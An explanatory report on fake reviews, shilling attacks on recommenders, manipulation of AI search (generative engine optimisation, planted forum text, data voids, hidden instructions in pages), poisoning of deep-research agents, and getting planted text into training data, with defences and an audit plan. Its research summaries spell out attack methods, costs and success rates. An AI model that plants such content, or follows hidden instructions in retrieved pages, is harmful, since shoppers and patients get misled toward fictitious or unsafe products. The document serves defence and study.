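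The effect of the present situation on Amazon is less clear, because the 2024 draft describes a slight gain in its text but shows a loss in its totals. The later version, *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025), concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. The model also leaves out some long-run effects, such as whether bought reviews help good newcomers get started.

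### AI summaries of reviews

Amazon has shown AI summaries above its reviews since August 2023. One model picks out themes that many reviews mention, another classifies each mention as positive or negative, and a language model writes a short paragraph from the results. Unlike a star average, this method leaves out reviews that don't mention a chosen theme.

That could favour fakes, because people paid to review a blender they never used will probably all praise the same general merits. Zhai and Ching (2026) tested this idea in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*. In archived Amazon reviews, 50 percent of likely fakes shared a common theme with other reviews of the product, compared with 42 percent of the rest. The likely fakes were also longer, at 61 words to 45, and more positive than honest reviews that also gave five stars.

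Suppose a product has 30 fake reviews, all positive, and 70 honest ones, half of them positive. Overall, 65 percent of the reviews are positive. If the summary uses 50 percent of the fake reviews and 42 percent of the honest ones, 67 percent of the reviews it uses are positive, so it adds slightly to the distortion the fake reviews already cause.

Zhai and Ching then looked at the summaries of 16,921 products that Amazon was showing in September 2025. They couldn't see which reviews were fake, so they relied on indirect signs:

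- **Products sold by Amazon itself.** Amazon very rarely buys fake reviews. But it also chooses what to sell, so its products may differ in other ways.
- **Low grades from RateBud, a commercial site that rates the credibility of reviews.** RateBud considers the text and timing of reviews, among other things, so its grades may partly reflect the same features that the researchers were measuring.
- **Sellers and reviewers whom earlier researchers had identified.** This is the most direct evidence, but Amazon had already removed about 36 percent of those fakes by 2023. Zhai and Ching therefore used it only for the archived reviews.

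The comparisons were between products on the same page of search results, adjusted for ratings. Summaries of products sold by Amazon were about 0.07 stars less positive than those of other products. Among products from other sellers, those with low RateBud grades had summaries about 0.1 stars more positive than the rest.

The best check on these results compares products by price. Sellers have to refund fake reviewers, so fake reviews cost more for expensive products and should be rarer. Above $100, the gap between Amazon's products and other sellers' disappeared, as expected if fake reviews caused it. More expensive products may differ in other ways, but this pattern makes it harder to attribute the gap to a general difference between Amazon and its competitors.

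The evidence on sales is weaker. After Amazon introduced the summaries, products with low RateBud grades improved their sales ranks by about 20 percent relative to others, and Amazon's own products slipped by about 10 percent. But the grades date from 2025, while the sales data cover 2022 to 2024. A product whose sales grew quickly in those years might have gained reviews so fast that it later looked suspicious, even if the summaries didn't contribute to that growth.

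Zhai and Ching warn that a more accurate version of the current method would worsen the bias, because it would find the repeated themes more reliably. An operator could instead exclude suspected fakes before summarising, or give every review the same total weight whether or not it mentions a popular theme, though both ideas still need testing.

### Reviews written with AI

A review written with AI isn't necessarily fake, since a real customer may want help with the wording. *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025) ran reviews of 3,082 San Francisco restaurants on Yelp, and of cameras and related products on Amazon, through an AI detector called ZeroGPT. The reviews it flagged got fewer votes for being useful, by 0.17 standard deviations on Yelp and 0.14 on Amazon.

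Detectors make mistakes, and people who use AI may write differently even without it, so the researchers also ran experiments. Labeling a review as AI-written lowered readers' opinion of it, even when a person had written it. Adding to the label that the review was based on a verified experience largely removed this effect. Readers who believed a person was the author rated AI-written reviews no lower than human ones.

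Readers seem to take AI authorship as a sign that a review is fake. It is more useful for an operator to check whether the reviewer used the product than whether AI wrote the review. The field data end in 2023, so readers today may be more used to AI writing, or better or worse at noticing it.

### Ratings injected into recommender systems

Recommendation models can learn from ratings without reading any text. A simple one predicts how much you will like a product by averaging the ratings of the users with tastes most like yours. A seller can exploit this by creating accounts that rate popular products the way most people do and give five stars to the seller's own product. Researchers call this a shilling attack.

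Suppose the system predicts your rating of a diet pill by averaging the ratings of your ten nearest neighbours, the users whose ratings are most like yours, and that average is 3. If fake accounts take four of the ten places and each gives the pill 5, while the other six users still average 3, the prediction rises to (6 × 3 + 4 × 5) ÷ 10 = 3.8. The same accounts could lower the predicted rating of a rival's product by giving it one star.

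The attack's weak point is its camouflage, the fake accounts' ratings of popular products. If the system counts only ratings from verified buyers, each fake account has to buy those products as well. Ten $20 products for each of the four accounts would cost $800, less anything recovered by reselling them. An operator can also cap how often the system uses one account as a neighbour, though this reduces the influence of honest users with unusually typical tastes too.

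### Checking purchases

In He and colleagues' sample of Amazon reviews, a "verified purchase" mark revealed little about honesty. The mark appeared on 98 percent of the reviews that Amazon later deleted and 96 percent of those it kept. Paid reviewers get the mark because they buy the product. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) lists other ways to get around the check, such as sending packages to random addresses registered to Amazon accounts, or taking over the reviews of a different product.

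Verification still makes fake reviews more expensive, especially fake reviews of a competitor's product. In the earlier example, buying a review of your own $25 product costs about $19 because most of the price comes back to you, while buying one of a competitor's $25 product costs about $27 because you recover none of the price. This is one reason sellers on Amazon are unlikely to buy bad reviews of competitors, according to He and colleagues. Earlier research on hotels did find signs of fake negative reviews on sites that didn't require proof of a stay.

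### Finding and deleting fakes

Hollenbeck points out in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* that filtering by text has become harder because the people paid to write reviews are trying to get past the filter. Published accuracy figures can also be misleading, because researchers often pay people to write fake reviews and take the honest ones from Amazon. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* found that a detector did almost as well when both sets were truthful and differed only in their source, because it had largely learned to recognise the source.

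Looking at who reviews what is more promising. Sellers in the Facebook groups draw on the same limited pool of reviewers, so their products have unusually many reviewers in common. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) uses this overlap to find sellers who buy fake reviews, and Gandhi and colleagues used the method to estimate how many of each product's reviews were fake. Amazon's purge in March 2020 also focused on particular reviewers rather than products.

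The purge is the best evidence that deletion can work. It removed reviews while the campaigns were under way, so the sellers got almost nothing for their money. Amazon usually deletes reviews later, which gave other sellers weeks of extra sales first. An operator with limited staff should therefore probably check new reviews quickly before working through old ones.

Amazon could also have used its search rankings to discourage sellers from buying reviews. Products with bought reviews kept their better positions in search results for at least two months after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, even as the products' sales and ratings fell. He and colleagues suggest lowering these positions. This would remove a benefit that seems to remain after the reviews are deleted.

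### Telling shoppers

When Yelp catches a business with fake reviews, it puts a public alert on the business's page, usually for 90 days. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, 2026) compared 4,963 businesses that received an alert between 2012 and 2023 with about 150,000 others. The alerted businesses' ratings fell immediately. In the paper's experiments and field data, people thought better of the platform after seeing an alert, and reviewers who had written about an alerted business later wrote better reviews of other businesses.

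Alerts may therefore solve part of the problem that Gandhi and colleagues identified, since the platform removes the fake reviews and gets credit for doing so. But Yelp chose which businesses got alerts, and it removes the fake reviews from a business's average at the same time. Some of the fall in a displayed rating could come from that removal rather than from customers' reactions.

General warnings can help too. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 10,000 people in the UK used an imitation of Amazon to choose among five equally priced products, one better than the rest and one worse. Teaching people about fake reviews reduced the harm from those reviews by 44 percent. The effect may vary between shoppers. In Knapp's theoretical model, in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, raising awareness has opposite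 effects on naive shoppers and those who already know about fakes.

### Choosing and vouching for reviewers

Badges for trusted reviewers seem to reassure readers. In Knight and colleagues' comparison of the same Yelp reviewers before and after ChatGPT's release, the penalty for AI use applied only to reviews without an "Elite" badge. This shows that readers trust the badge, but it doesn't show that badged reviewers are honest. A badge also makes an account worth more to someone buying reviews, and sellers in the Facebook groups were already asking for accounts with a good history.

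It is safer for the platform to choose the reviewers itself. Amazon's Vine programme gives people free products but doesn't let sellers choose the recipients or make the reward depend on a good review. Amazon also selected the reviewers for its Early Reviewer Program, and He and colleagues found that it deleted none of that programme's reviews. They suggest that the selection made fake reviews much less likely, although Amazon may also have been reluctant to delete reviews it had sponsored.

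### Legal penalties

The FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule, in effect since October 2024, bans fake reviews, payment for positive reviews, and reviews by employees or relatives who don't disclose the connection. According to BCLP's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026), it also forbids companies from hiding reviews because they are negative or presenting their own websites as independent sources of reviews.

KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. If each of 35 fake reviews counted as a separate violation, the total could reach $1.86 million. By the deterrence condition, a seller who stood to gain $4,500 should stop if the chance of paying $1.86 million were above a quarter of 1 percent.

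The chance may be lower than that. DLA Piper (2025) counted only one case alleging a breach of the rule in its first fourteen months. That case, against a company called Growth Cave, centred on false claims about earnings. Research assistants for He et al. had found about 1,500 products in nine months by browsing Facebook. Many sellers are also outside the United States, where collecting a penalty is harder.

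Enforcement has since picked up. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies on December 22, 2025. The letters concerned conduct such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. In a later case against Premium Home Service, the government asked for civil penalties under the rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

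Newsroom America (2026) reports two further cases that involved reviews among other allegations. In October 2026 a federal court halted the operations of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of using deceptive reviews and false promises to sell help to victims of sextortion. In November the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over claims that included suppressing negative reviews. The payment also covers shipping and supply-chain claims, so it reveals little about what tampering with reviews alone would cost a company.

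The FTC has retreated from pursuing the makers of AI writing tools. In 2024 it banned the company Rytr from offering a service that generated reviews. In December 2025 it decided that its complaint had been legally insufficient and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Mondaq.

British and European law puts more responsibility on whoever publishes the reviews. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and requires publishers to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Since May 2022, businesses in the EU that show reviews have had to explain whether and how they check that the reviewers are real customers. They must also take reasonable steps to check reviews before claiming they are genuine. These duties matter because a platform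 may not profit from doing this work voluntarily, as the simulations of Amazon suggest.

### How a defence fails

A fall in fake reviews on one site may mean that the trade has moved elsewhere. Facebook periodically deleted the groups that He and colleagues were watching, but new ones soon appeared. Similar groups served sellers on Walmart and Wayfair. CX Dive reports that Amazon and the Better Business Bureau have jointly sued the operators of a website, alleging that it sold fake reviews aimed at both of them. Sellers can also switch to planting forum posts for chatbots to pick up.

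An operator therefore needs to watch the market for fake reviews as well as its own site. In 2020 most sellers offered reviewers only a refund, with no commission. If commissions rise after the site adds a new check, faking has probably become harder. If they stay the same and the number of requests doesn't fall, the check may mostly have changed which reviews get through.

Deleting honest reviews is harder to notice, because the people affected may stop writing. UCLA Anderson Review describes a test based on data about reviewers that is 93 percent accurate. Suppose sellers bought reviews for 50 of 1,000 products, and the test is equally accurate for those products and the rest. It would flag about 47 of the 50, but also about 67 of the other 950. Most flags would be wrong, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic penalty.

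Similar wording is even weaker evidence that a review is fake. In Zhai and Ching's archive, 44 percent of honest five-star reviews shared a common theme with others, not far below the 50 percent for likely fakes. An operator can estimate how many honest reviews it has deleted by checking a random sample of deleted reviews by hand, including some whose authors didn't appeal.

Severe penalties also create the risk that a competitor will frame an honest seller by buying five-star reviews of its product. At about $27 each, 35 reviews of a $25 product would cost roughly $960, a low price for getting a rival banned. Gandhi and colleagues found that buying negative reviews of competitors is usually much less profitable than buying positive ones for yourself, but their calculation doesn't cover positive reviews bought to trigger a punishment.

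Yelp's two kinds of alert differ in how well they protect against this. Yelp posts one after finding evidence that somebody offered money, discounts or gifts for reviews. It can post the other after a cluster of positive reviews comes from the same internet address, which a competitor could arrange. An operator can safely delete reviews because of such a cluster, but should look for a payment or message that leads back to the seller before banning them.

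## Defending AI search against text written to be cited

If buying reviews becomes harder, a seller can try to influence AI search instead by writing text for the pages that the search looks up. This text may be true and useful, so a search operator can't treat all of it as fraud.

### From question to citation

Most AI search systems go through the five steps below. Publishers don't control these steps, but they can try to influence each one.

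| Step | What the system does | What a publisher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Query expansion | Turns the question into one or more searches | Cover many phrasings, or get people to ask about a new term |
| Retrieval | Collects pages that match the searches | Publish on sites that already come up |
| Reranking | Orders the pages by relevance and keeps the best few | Answer the likely question directly |
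| Generation | Writes an answer from those pages | Supply facts that are easy to reuse |
| Citation | Links parts of the answer to pages | Make claims specific enough to attribute |

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* that the cut-off after reranking makes the process sensitive to small changes. If a system keeps five pages, a page that moves from sixth place to fifth starts to influence the answer. When they reworded 30 questions without changing the meaning, the Gemini models they tested cited a different set of sites every time.

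A page has to get through every step. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance that an answer cites a page as

chance of searching × chance of retrieving the page × chance of citing it once retrieved

Suppose a system searches the web for half of all questions, retrieves a particular page in 10 percent of those searches, and cites it 40 percent of the times it is retrieved. The page is then cited in 2 percent of answers. A rewrite that raises the citation rate to 50 percent but lowers the retrieval rate to 7 percent would reduce that share to 1.75 percent. The share also depends on how often the system searches. In one study that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT answered without searching the web 57.8 percent of the time.

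### The experiment behind "up to 40 percent"

Aggarwal and colleagues named GEO and published the first large experiment on it in 2024. According to Martinez, they took 10,000 questions and gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, the top five Google results for each. They then rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways and compared the resulting answers with those based on the original page.

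The main measure was a page's share of the words in the answer, with earlier passages counting for more. Before any changes, the chosen page averaged 19.3 percent. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2 percent, a relative gain of about 41 percent, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2 percent. Keyword stuffing, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7 percent.

In the experiment behind the 40 percent figure, the researchers had already given the model the page, so they didn't test whether a search would find it. They didn't measure clicks or sales either. Marketers still often present the figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The five pages' shares add up to 100 percent, so when adding quotations raised one page's share by 7.9 points, the other four lost 7.9 points between them. The researchers also didn't strictly require the added statistics to be true.

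Later studies support some of the original findings. Martinez concludes that the two most reliable influences are how directly a page addresses the question and how high it appears among the pages the model reads. Easily extracted facts, such as prices and definitions, help in some settings, but standard recipes mostly don't help. C-SEO Bench tested 54 combinations of technique and subject and found a significant improvement in only three, and the gains shrank as more pages adopted the same technique.

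Rewriting can even backfire. In SAGEO Arena, a test that includes retrieval and reranking, optimizing only the body of a page made it about 9 percent less likely to reach the top 20 results and reduced final citations by 6 percent. The evidence that GEO brings in more visitors is weaker still. On one website that tried it, referrals from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but referrals to pages it had not changed rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew.

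Martinez found no technique that consistently affected, across platforms and over time, whether AI search finds a page. This should make sellers sceptical of GEO agencies. The finding is less reassuring for operators, because a seller can also add text to pages the system already finds, or choose a subject nobody else has written about.

### Manipulating pages the system already reads

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) created web pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between the invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon. Bing Copilot recommended an invented camera 34.0 percent of the time. When an invented camera's page contained text designed to manipulate the model, the rate rose to 59.4 percent, slightly above the 57.9 percent for the real cameras.

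The researchers had to tell Bing to look at their website, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary shopper would have encountered the fake camera. They reported the problem in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections. Their more lasting result is that, with four products on offer, each seller did better by manipulating the system whatever the others did, but when several did so, all of them got fewer recommendations than if none had. Honest sellers therefore have a reason to want enforcement, even if it restricts them too.

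A seller can influence an AI search system's answers without a page of its own if the system relies on pages that anyone can add to. Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, often return to the same forum threads and videos. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested how much this matters by altering search results on their way to three open-source agents, so nothing false appeared on the real web. For each of 11 topics, they chose one frequently retrieved page and added about 13 words recommending something fictitious, such as a restaurant. Across 176 questions on these topics, the agents received the altered page in 57 to 76 percent of runs, and 22 to 37 percent of all reports mentioned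 the fictitious entity.

They also added about 130 words to each of three full Reddit threads. The additions made up at most 4 percent of what the agents read. When an altered thread came up, the report still mentioned the fictitious entity 30 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the agent.

Results varied a lot by topic. Once the agents had received the planted text, 45 to 100 percent of their reports mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service, but at most 30 percent mentioned an invented cryptocurrency. The altered page never appeared for weight-loss supplements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be more sceptical of unfamiliar cryptocurrencies.

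Forum moderators have seen sellers attempt this, which led r/biohackers to ban new peptide posts. In response to such accounts, Zhang and colleagues tested one agent on 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. The agent received the planted text for 21.5 percent of the questions and mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of its reports. That rate is lower than in the main experiment, but worrying for unapproved drugs.

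Testing the attack on commercial agents would have meant posting falsehoods online, so the researchers counted the agents' citations instead. Sites with user-generated content received 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, compared with 0.4 percent of those from OpenAI's equivalent. An operator should therefore measure how much its own system depends on such sites before assuming that the open-source results apply.

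### Planting pages on the live web

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in which researchers posted a made-up concept on the real web and AI search tools picked it up within a week. Eight of the ten services tested cited it. Southern's count of four covers only the English-language services.

The researchers first collected 17,211 citations to see where each service gets its information. Each service's 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5 and 70.8 percent of its citations. They then tested 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited sites. Fifteen had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

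The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. One article on a site that a service often cited had more effect than over 20 matching posts on sites it rarely cited. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site received no citations within a week.

A made-up concept is the easiest case because no other page discusses it. Competition from other pages may explain why the researchers' posts on other topics mostly failed. Liu and colleagues don't claim that a publisher can reliably control any answer it chooses.

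In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied data voids, or subjects with little reliable coverage. They published one page on each of 56 such subjects and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page or its content appeared in 31 percent of the test conditions. This rose to 42.3 percent when the page was on an established site, or on a new one that the researchers had submitted for indexing. Only 26.8 percent of the answers that used planted content warned the user about it, and asking in a sceptical tone helped little.

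These questions were about the planted subject. A parent who asks whether an invented supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe may get an answer based on the seller's page, but Guerra and colleagues didn't test whether Ulvexa would come up when a parent asks for safe supplements in general. Getting it mentioned there is probably much harder. Martinez reviews a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4 percent of the products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3 percent of answers to general questions. Sellers who exploit a data void still have to spread the product's name somewhere else first.

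Trying to get text cited by AI search can cost very little. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms, and within an hour one AI search service had cited one of them. A single purchase is little evidence of how often such vendors succeed. But the 13 posts cost less than the $19 a seller might spend on one fake review of a $25 product. A seller who makes $8 on each sale would need only two extra sales to recover the $14.

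The problem also occurs outside experiments. Wen and colleagues cite an entry in the OECD's AI Incident Monitor about a 2026 case in China, where AI systems allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products after a GEO-style campaign. The weakness is common among Chinese services too, since four of the six in Liu and colleagues' experiment cited the made-up concept.

### Helpful, undisclosed or false

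A page that helps a model find a correct fact may use the same techniques as one that misleads it. Martinez proposes four tests for telling them apart. A page rewritten to be cited must keep the original facts and qualifications, add only real evidence, inform the reader rather than give the model hidden instructions, and both disclose commercial interests and treat competitors fairly. The table applies these tests to the seller of a diet pill.

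| What the seller does | Test it fails | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Moves accurate dosage and trial results to the top of its own page | None | Leave it alone |
| Has an employee praise the pill accurately on a forum, posing as a customer | Disclosure | Label it or give it less weight |
| Cites a trial that never took place | Real evidence | Exclude the claim |
| Hides instructions to the model in its page | Information, not orders | Remove the instructions and investigate the site |

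An operator can check the claimed trial against a registry. The employee's comment is harder to check, because a satisfied customer could have written the same words. To decide whether a comment is undisclosed promotion, the operator needs evidence about who wrote it, such as the account's history or a record of payment, which a filter that only reads text can't provide.

### Filters that read the pages

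Many filters flag strange writing, but text planted by marketers usually reads normally. Zhang and colleagues tried three detectors based on how poorly a language model predicts a passage. Forum snippets with planted text were, on average, more fluent than ordinary ones, so a filter that removed awkward writing would tend to discard real people's comments and keep the advertisements.

Comparing finished reports didn't work either. A manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other. Adding one recommendation changes little of a long report, even if that recommendation is the part the user acts on.

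General safety filters are also a poor fit, because they screen for things like hate speech or dangerous instructions. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested three of them on 247 questions. For each question, the researchers prepared three versions of one web page: the original, an honest rewrite, and a rewrite in a similar style that contained a false claim. Three open-weight models then answered the question from a version of that page and four unchanged pages.

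Without a defence, the false claim succeeded 55.7 percent of the time, counting hedged answers as half a success. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, reduced this only to 52.5 percent. Granite Guardian, from IBM, had no statistically significant effect on average. With one of the models, it made results worse for 74 questions and better for 57. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it sometimes removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim.

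Zheng and colleagues then trained a small detector to separate false rewrites from honest ones. It cut the attack success rate to 29.2 percent, a relative reduction of 47.6 percent. It blocked 10.3 percent of retrieved passages when the false rewrite was among them, and 2.2 percent when the honest one was. When a different AI model wrote the attacks from independently written instructions, the relative reduction fell to 32 percent. The researchers didn't test attackers who know about the detector and write to avoid it, as a determined seller would.

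In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a defence called GEO Defender. They trained a reranker to place original pages above GEO rewrites of them, and gave the answering model written advice on choosing sources, which another model had compiled from successful and failed defences. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell from 50.3 to 6.2 percent. Simply warning the models about manipulated sources reduced it only to 47.0 percent.

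The reranker and the advice have different side effects. For GPT-5.5, either one alone cut the attack's success rate from 45.5 percent to about 10 percent. But with the reranker alone, the model used ordinary pages 98.8 percent as much as it did without an attack, compared with 78.0 percent with the advice alone. Using both cut the success rate to 5.0 percent and kept the use of ordinary pages at 86.7 percent. An operator who values a broad range of sources might sensibly use only the reranker.

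GEO Defender's results look much better than those of Zheng and colleagues' detector, but the two defences do different jobs. The rewritten pages in Li and colleagues' experiments kept the facts of the originals, so GEO Defender learned to demote pages for being optimised, whether or not they misled anyone. It might demote a clinic's page that had been reorganised to make accurate prices easier to find. The experiment wouldn't have detected this harm, because it measured the use of pages that nobody had rewritten.

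A third approach is to rerank pages so that those that fit poorly with the rest lose influence. Martinez reports that one such method, GRADA, cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80 percent with little loss of accuracy. If eight independent pages report that a pill doesn't work and two planted pages praise it, the planted pages should lose influence because they are outnumbered. But the method needs independent sources, and in a data void there may not be any. If the only pages about a new pill are five planted ones, they will all agree, so none will stand out.

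| Defence | Attack success | Effect on other material |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt (Li and colleagues) | 50.3% → 47.0% | Use of ordinary pages fell from 87.8% to 83.3% of the no-attack level |
| GEO Defender (Li and colleagues) | 50.3% → 6.2% | Use of ordinary pages rose from 87.8% to 94.1%; honest rewrites not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 (Zheng and colleagues) | 55.7% → 52.5% | Blocked 0.5% of passages in the honest-rewrite test |
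| Dedicated detector (Zheng and colleagues) | 55.7% → 29.2% | Blocked 2.2% of passages in the honest-rewrite test |
| GRADA (reported by Martinez) | Up to about 80% lower for some attacks | Limited loss of accuracy |

Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the answer relies on the rewritten page, while Zheng and colleagues count it as successful when the answer repeats a false claim, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

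### Weighing sources and interests

An operator could avoid planted forum comments by blocking forums. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with user-generated content, one agent retrieved about 10 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes. A reader who wants to know how a vacuum cleaner holds up after two years may therefore lose more than the score suggests when owners' comments are blocked. Blocking forums also doesn't remove planted text on other sites.

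Giving sources different weights is less drastic. Liu and colleagues' findings suggest that AI search may judge a new post on a popular site by the site's reputation. An operator could instead consider how hard it was to publish there and how old the account is. It would need to weigh each comment separately, because someone can add an advertisement to a trusted ten-year-old thread. None of these studies measured how well such weighting works. Sellers would respond by buying older accounts, as they already do for reviews, but this would at least raise their cost above $14.

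There is equally little evidence that checking for conflicts of interest works. Martinez recommends it but gives no success rates. Wen and colleagues propose labelling an answer when a source it relies on contains a clear commercial signal, such as an affiliate link or a sponsorship tag. They would accept missing some cases to avoid false labels.

Labels can put companies that mark their posts as sponsored at a disadvantage, because companies that hide their role may get no label. Wen and colleagues note that firms that hide commercial motives can already outperform those that advertise openly, and labels alone could widen the gap. They therefore also recommend demoting or excluding sources caught using covert tactics. Sellers have a reason to disclose an interest only if the penalty for hiding it hurts them more than the label does.

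Search engines' spam policies work in a similar way. Google prohibits practices such as keyword stuffing and link farming in ordinary search, as Nestaas and colleagues note, and a site that breaks the rules can lose its ranking and much of what it hoped to gain. These policies also partly protect AI search, which often starts from ordinary search results. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which AI search systems filtered out 98.2 percent of traditional search spam at the retrieval step. But text aimed at language models still got through, so an operator can't rely on the search engine alone.

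### The objection from small publishers

Strict filters against promotional text could hurt honest small businesses more than large ones. Martinez warns that they may penalise small publishers for describing their own products, but that lenient filters favour whoever can produce the most text.

The first danger is that the defences above could drop a small business from the answers even though it has done nothing wrong. Thousands of independent pages discuss a famous phone, so its maker's website hardly matters. A new bakery may have only its own site and two reviews. Reranking by agreement gives the bakery little support, weighting by reputation counts against it, and a filter like GEO Defender might demote it because its owner followed advice to put the opening hours in a table.

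But weak enforcement doesn't protect the bakery either. If rivals can buy 13 posts for $14, it has to buy some too or risk losing customers, which is the trap Nestaas and colleagues found. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose filters carefully, but not to abandon them.

One compromise is to require stronger evidence for some claims than for others. An operator could accept the bakery's own page as evidence of its prices and opening hours, but require an independent source before telling users that it makes the best bread in town. Flagged pages could still supply basic facts but have less influence on comparisons and recommendations. Sellers would also gain less from filling a data void, because an uncorroborated page couldn't establish that a supplement is safe.

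### An audit an operator can run

An operator can test a defence privately, without posting anything false online:

1. **Choose the questions.** Take about 40 from real use, including some where a recommendation is worth money and some on subjects with little coverage. Write four wordings of each.
2. **Map the sources.** Record which sites the answers cite, then check how quickly a new account could publish on the most common ones.
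3. **Prepare three versions of a page.** For each question, save the search results and make an honest rewrite and a false rewrite of one page, as Zheng and colleagues did. Keep a mix of large and small publishers.
4. **Swap the versions inside the system.** Replace the page in the saved results, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that the false version never reaches the public.
5. **Run everything with the defence on and off.** Martinez suggests seven or eight repetitions as a starting point, because answers vary. Eight repetitions would produce 40 × 4 × 8 × 3 × 2 = 7,680 answers.
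6. **Count harm and collateral damage separately.** Measure how often answers repeat the false claim, how often they cite the honest rewrite, and whether small publishers fare worse than large ones.

Repeated answers to one question resemble each other, so the operator should calculate its margin of error from the 40 questions, not the 7,680 answers. It should also keep answers in which the system didn't search or cite anything, because leaving them out would make every page look more visible than it is.

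This test doesn't cover retrieval, so the operator also needs to watch the live system. Wen and colleagues suggest asking a fixed set of questions daily for two weeks and then weekly, and recording the answers and citations. They estimate that an outside auditor could do this through public interfaces for roughly $50 to $300. A site that suddenly becomes a common source for one kind of product is worth investigating. The operator can also track what GEO vendors charge, just as a review site can track the commissions paid for fake reviews.

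A defence can work well on average and still harm small publishers. Suppose it reduces answers that repeat the false claim from 40 to 10 percent, while citations of honest rewrites fall from 30 to 28 percent. If one-sixth of the pages come from small publishers, and citations of their honest rewrites fall from 20 to 8 percent, their pages account for the entire two-point drop. The operator should then relax the filter for basic facts on small publishers' own pages and run the test again.

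## Judging text placed for the next training run

An AI search operator can block a planted page the day it discovers the page, but a developer that has already trained a model on it may have to retrain the model to undo the effect. Developers therefore need to judge text before training, usually without knowing who paid for it.

### From a web page to a model's weights

Many developers start with Common Crawl, whose monthly releases cover roughly 2 billion pages each. Its crawler doesn't run scripts, so a site's design affects what ends up in the archive. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked at Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that republish state media under other names. Many Glassbridge articles load through JavaScript, and the archived copies DFRLab checked contained no article text. But press releases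 on Glassbridge sites were readable without scripts, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could complete one almost word for word.

People who don't own a site can post comments on other people's. Graf and colleagues reached their 0.13 percent chance of getting a comment into training data by multiplying three rates:

3.4% (pages with comments) × 71.9% (comments that survive text extraction) × 5.5% (pages that pass the filters)

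Posting only where comments already appear raises the chance that a comment gets into the data to about 4 percent. Getting 250 comments in then takes about 6,300 posts instead of 190,000, if every site accepts them. Automated web advertising doesn't work because crawlers don't extract the text of the ads.

Developers then discard pages that look poor. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI used Reddit users' votes to do this, without the users knowing. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the company collected about 8 million pages from Reddit links that had earned at least 3 karma, a score based on users' votes. Anyone with a few accounts could have voted a page into the dataset, but had little reason to before OpenAI described the rule. A developer who announced the same rule today would give sellers another reason to buy votes.

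Many developers now use a model to score pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared seven such methods, each of which rewards contributors for something different. For example, contributors can buy links to do well under a method that favours pages other pages are likely to link to, or write pages that sound helpful if the method prompts a language model to judge helpfulness.

Style alone can change the score a filter gives a document. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents to read like Wikipedia while keeping their information. Average scores on three filters that rate educational value from 0 to 5 rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a pass mark of 3, roughly 5 to 7 percent of documents went from failing to passing. That share is small, but the filters are public, so a contributor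 can keep rewriting a page until it passes.

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi counted documents contaminated by Russian propaganda in a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. The part rated high quality contained 30 per million, compared with 2 per million in the part rated low quality. This is a single blogger's count, but it is what one would expect if quality filters favor polished writing.

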